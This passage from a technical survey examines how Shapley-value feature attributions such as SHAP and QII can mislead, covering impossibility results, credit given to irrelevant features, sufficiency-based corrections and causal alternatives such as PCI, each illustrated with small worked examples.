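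People are also selective about causes. In an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, a beetle's wings grow long only at certain temperatures, and only if it has at least one of two mutations. If a beetle has both mutations, people prefer to cite the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary. The conflict between this preference and dividing the credit among all three conditions seems less fundamental than Kumar and colleagues think. If the conditions are independent and each holds half the time, the Shapley values are 11/24 for temperature and 1/12 for each mutation, so temperature still gets the most credit.

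Another problem, for somebody who wants a better outcome, is that a feature's positive score doesn't show whether raising the feature would help. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is 0, so a person with x = 1 has an output of 2 and a score of 2. That output is already the maximum, so raising x further wouldn't help, though she might conclude from her score that it would. Averaging over feature sets can't be the cause, because there is only one feature. Redrawing that feature at random, as in QII, also gives it an influence of 2.

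They cite evidence that users misread the scores. In a 2020 study by Kaur and others, many data scientists misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to judge whether a model was ready for deployment. In 2019, Weerts and others found no evidence that SHAP helped people assess whether predictions were correct. These studies tested SHAP as a whole, so they don't show how much of the confusion comes from the averaging.

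### Reference cases and interaction scores

Merrick and Taly's reply is to compare a person with explicit reference people, one at a time, as Baseline Shapley does. For the taxpayer with the input (1, 0), the four possible references give these scores:

| Reference return | Its output | Score of first box | Score of second box |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
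| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both averages are again 1/4, but the effects in the first two rows are real, because those returns differ from hers in only one box. In the third row both boxes differ, and each zero is the average of −1 and +1. An explicit reference therefore removes the average over people but not the average over orders.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) finds the reasons that US lenders must give when they refuse credit by comparing the refused applicant with reference applicants who passed. The method replaces whole groups of related fields together and averages the Shapley values over the references. The group with the largest score becomes the leading candidate for the stated reason. Replacing whole groups keeps related fields consistent, but the method does not check whether the combinations across groups are plausible. The scores account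 exactly for the applicant's disadvantage against the chosen references, but she might still be refused if she improved only the leading group.

Another reply is to report the interactions instead of dividing them among the features. If we start with both boxes unknown, each box alone scores 0 under exclusive-or and the pair scores 1/2, while under g each box scores 1/4 and the pair scores 0. Interaction scores therefore distinguish the two offices, but there are many more of them than feature scores. Thirteen features form 78 pairs, and 8,191 sets if we count every size from single features up.

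Interaction scores also depend on the direction of the calculation. QII starts from the complete return and randomizes its boxes, so under exclusive-or each box gets 1/2 alone and the pair gets −1/2. Dividing the interaction equally gives each box 1/4 in either direction. Anyone who publishes interaction scores should therefore state whether they were calculated by filling in unknown features or by randomizing known ones.

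### Different behaviour behind the same score

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) asks whether scores can at least show how the output responds to changes near a person's own values. Its main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if it satisfies efficiency, with its scores adding up to the difference between the model's output for the person and its average output over a baseline population. A method is linear if, in a model that adds up functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which follows the model's slope along a straight line from a baseline input to the person's input.

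An example with one feature shows how the proof works. Suppose equal numbers of people earn $20,000, $40,000 and $60,000, and two models both give 0.6 at $40,000 and 0.3 at the other two incomes. Just above $40,000, one model's output rises and the other's falls, so a small raise would help a person earning $40,000 under one model and hurt her under the other. The average output is 0.4 for both models, so any complete method gives her income a score of 0.2 under both.

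The theorem needs two assumptions:

1. The baseline includes values of the feature outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside that range with simple behaviour, made of straight pieces, outside it.

Neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption, but linear models don't. The features must also be continuous or have more than a few values, so the theorem doesn't cover two yes-or-no features.

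"No better than random guessing" has a precise meaning here. A user has to decide from the scores alone between two claims, for example that the output rises with income near $40,000 or that it falls. Take the lowest probability with which her rule accepts the first claim in any model where it is true, and the corresponding probability for the second claim. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

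where specificity is the first probability and sensitivity is the second. Tossing a coin gives 1/2 for each, so no rule based on the scores can promise more than a coin toss.

This result describes the worst case, and most models might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average performance over a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. Under their conditions, the sign of the score at x = 1 disagreed with the sign of the slope for between a quarter and half of the models, which is better than guessing but poor for such a simple family.

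They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, and explained 20 test cases per network. They used the explanations to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They checked these predictions by moving one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and running the model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods based on local behaviour, such as the slope at the test case's own values, sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

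SHAP compares a person with the whole population, so these tasks use it to answer a question that its definition doesn't cover. The experiments are still relevant because people use SHAP this way. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

The proof needs only one feature, so it doesn't depend on averaging over feature sets. It therefore also counts against using single-feature QII as a guide to the effects of small changes. Redrawing the income of the person earning $40,000 gives an influence of 0.2 under both models.

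### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether raising a feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01 or more, and she knows that the output never changes faster than the feature does. Five evenly spaced queries are enough, because if a change that large occurs anywhere in the range, the output at the nearest query must also differ from the original.

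The number of queries needed increases quickly when several features can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 random queries would detect such a sensitivity with more than 90% probability. The test never detects a sensitivity that doesn't exist, but it requires a known limit on how fast the output can change, because otherwise the queries could miss a narrow jump.

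Direct queries answer questions like "would a higher income help this applicant?" or "does the model respond to the watermark?", but they don't rank all the features. For the taxpayer, two queries, (0, 0) and (1, 1), show that changing either box alone would remove the flag.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a different limit, which arises when features are correlated and several models are equally good. In the two-coin example, model A uses only the first coin and model B only the second. A single ranking for both models must either be wrong about one of them or leave the coins tied. Averaging credit differently can't avoid this.

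### Credit for irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that Shapley values can mislead even when the yes-or-no rule being explained is fully known. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, which is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the decision. Equivalently, a relevant feature belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose change could reverse the decision.

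We can adapt one of their examples to a lender who checks the credit record of employed applicants and the savings of everyone else. The lender refuses an applicant who has a job, an earlier default and good savings. Her job and default together guarantee the refusal, so her savings are irrelevant. If all combinations of the three features are equally common, the Shapley values for approval are −1/4 for her job, −3/8 for her record and +1/8 for her savings.

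Her savings get credit because, if we don't yet know that she has a job, learning that she has savings raises her chance of approval from 1/2 to 3/4. The score correctly describes this change in expectation, but she would be wrong to conclude from it that the lender had counted her savings in her favour.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score in absolute value. The paper rejects the defence that a score's sign shows which way the feature pushes the prediction, because this feature plays no part in producing or changing the prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

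In *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) raise and answer the objections that these examples might be rare and that some of them treat class labels as numbers. They prove that arbitrarily many yes-or-no classifiers have the problem, and that it also affects models with numerical outputs, including smooth ones. The proofs do not show how often developers train such models.

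One of their models has two yes-or-no features and these outputs, with a free parameter set to 1/2:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), the first feature alone guarantees the output 1, yet it scores 0 and the second feature scores 1/2. The first feature adds 1/2 to the expected output if it becomes known first and subtracts 1/2 if it becomes known second, so its contributions cancel.

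Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, attribute such results to the value function alone. The averaging also contributes, because the same expected outputs give a correct answer without it. Randomizing only the first feature changes the expected output from 1 to 3/2, while randomizing only the second leaves it at 1. More generally, changing an irrelevant feature alone cannot reverse a decision, since the feature would then be relevant. Single-feature QII therefore always gives irrelevant features zero, although it can also give zero to relevant ones, as it did to both features of the young applicant with a low income.

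QII can also measure whether the output stays the same, rather than how large the output is. The Shapley values for the input (1, 1) then become 1/2 and 0, as they should. But this doesn't correct the score for the applicant with savings. Her savings still score 1/8 in absolute value, because her decision is already yes or no.

### Corrected scores

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé keep the Shapley value and replace the expected output with a test of sufficiency:

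v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the decision, and 0 otherwise

An irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so its score is always zero. The scores are now 1/2 for the applicant's job, 1/2 for her default and 0 for her savings. Adding a feature can't make a sufficient set insufficient, so contributions can't be negative and can't cancel out.

The corrected scores are still averages over feature sets. For example, if a model checks whether an odd number of three boxes is ticked, each box gets a corrected score of 1/3, but randomizing any one box reverses the result half the time. A positive corrected score therefore shows that a feature is relevant, but doesn't measure the size of an effect.

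Checking a guarantee over every possible input is difficult for large models. In their software, nuSHAP, Marques-Silva and colleagues check it only against a sample of inputs. They acknowledge that the resulting explanations are accurate for the sample but may not match the model. In the two-coin example, if the sample contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1), either coin alone is sufficient for model A's output, so both score 1/2 even though the model ignores the second coin.

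They compared nuSHAP with the SHAP software on ten data tables and a set of handwritten digits, using the same samples for both. The two methods' rankings of the top five features had almost nothing in common. Like several earlier comparisons, this shows only that the two definitions disagree, so the case for the corrected one has to come from the examples.

Some of the same researchers soon found the corrected scores too coarse. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) point out in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* that every insufficient set has a value of zero, even if one set rules out far more ways of reversing the decision than another. They count the altered inputs that reverse the decision with a minimal set of changes, and credit the features that rule out those inputs when kept fixed.

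In their example, reversing the decision requires changing two of three features. One altered input reverses it with changes to features 1 and 2, four with changes to features 1 and 3, and two with changes to features 2 and 3. The corrected scores are 1/3 for every feature, but the Shapley values with the new value function are 5/6, 1/2 and 1, so feature 3 ranks first. A count of altered inputs can depend on how many values the data allow for each feature, which was also a weakness of the 2015 measure. Their implementation should reduce this problem by using proportions instead of counts.

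In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) still defend sufficiency as the basis for attribution. They present another decision tree in which one feature alone guarantees the prediction but has a SHAP score of 0, while the other two features score 0.08 and −0.5.

*Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) reports that the SHAP software assigned nonzero scores to inputs with no connection to the network's hidden layer. Such inputs can't affect the output, so their exact marginal scores are zero. The error must come from the software's estimates or its treatment of missing values. It is therefore weaker evidence against the definition than the decision trees are.

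### Actual causes, necessity and sufficiency

A different approach gives up dividing the output and asks whether a feature was necessary or sufficient for the outcome. Pearl defined two probabilities for this purpose:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, among cases where both occurred.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the cause would have produced the outcome, among cases where neither occurred.

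For the first box at the exclusive-or office, the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are both 1. For a high income at the lender who approves only old applicants with high incomes, the probability of necessity is 1. The probability of sufficiency is 1/2, because half the applicants with low incomes are young, and the lender would refuse them even if their incomes were high. An analyst with access to the model can find these numbers by rerunning it. For outcomes in the world, nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person if the feature had been different, so observational data often determine only a range for each probability.

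*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, September 2026) combined these probabilities with Halpern's theory of actual causes. Its opening example is a bank that checks the credit of men and rejects everyone else outright. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her. Changing only her gender or only her credit would not have got her the loan. But if we change her gender and keep fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check, she gets it. Under Halpern's theory, her gender is therefore the cause.

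Their method, probabilistic causal impact (PCI), turns this reasoning into a score:

1. Build a causal model of the whole process, including intermediate events such as the credit check.
2. Draw a random set of candidate causes, and a random set of other variables to keep at their actual values.
3. Draw alternative values for the candidates. Calculate what the outcome would have been with those values and with the original ones.
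4. Score how far the outcome was necessary and sufficient in this sense, and average the scores over many draws.

Urbaniak and colleagues compare PCI with SHAP and Causal SHAP, by which they mean the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues, not the method of Ng and colleagues. In their assessment, Causal SHAP is only partly grounded in causality and doesn't account for which causal paths were active in a particular case. They judge that PCI meets both of these requirements and their other two, wide applicability and manageable computation.

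PCI ranked Alice's credit above her gender when no variables were kept fixed, but ranked gender first when some were. In a second example, keeping variables fixed increased the margin between an intermediate variable and its upstream cause from 0.034 to 0.133. PCI also agreed with the theory of actual causes in all ten checks on an artificial model.

The example is less damaging to Shapley values than it first appears. Alice's bank makes the decisions given by the rule "male AND good credit". Another bank could make the same decisions by checking credit first, and gender only for applicants who pass. At that bank, her credit would be the actual cause. A method with only black-box access cannot distinguish the two banks, so it must treat gender and credit alike, whether or not it averages over sets. If half the applicants are men and half of each sex has good credit, the marginal and causal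 Shapley values are both −1/8 for each feature.

Urbaniak and colleagues also say that SHAP attributes by correlation, which is true of the conditional value function but not of the marginal one.

PCI is an average over sets of variables. Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a variable's score is positive exactly when it is an actual cause, so an average can still show whether a variable is a cause. The size of the score depends on how the analyst weights the sets. To defend this weighting, they compare two fires. In the first, somebody drops a lit match beside a fuel pump. In the second, he drops it two hundred feet away, and a squirrel catches fire and carries the flames to the petrol station. Giving little weight to such unlikely circumstances lowers his score for the second fire.

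The method needs a complete causal model that can simulate what would have happened, while causal Shapley values need only data and a graph. Sampling can also miss a cause that appears only when particular variables stay fixed. In the worst case, finding such a cause takes as much work as checking every set.

### Which criticisms apply to QII

The criticisms don't apply equally to single-feature QII and to its Shapley and Banzhaf averages.

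| Criticism | Redrawing one input | QII averages | Value functions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score may match no single intervention | No | Yes | All, if features interact |
| The score doesn't show what a small change would do | Yes | Yes | Those that compare with a population average |
| An irrelevant feature can get credit | No | Yes | Marginal, conditional and causal |
| A feature the program ignores can get credit | No | No | Conditional and causal, and sufficiency checked on a sample |
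| Two programs with the same decisions but different steps get the same score | Yes | Yes | All that use only inputs and outputs |

The averages can still reveal influences that redrawing one input misses. In the earlier example, where the model follows the majority of three fields that each match gender, only redrawing two or more fields together closes the gap between men and women. Each field has a Shapley value of 1/3 and a Banzhaf index of 1/2. These numbers differ because the formulas weight the sets differently, and neither is the effect of redrawing any set of fields. But both are positive, which gives an auditor a reason to redraw the fields together and report that effect.
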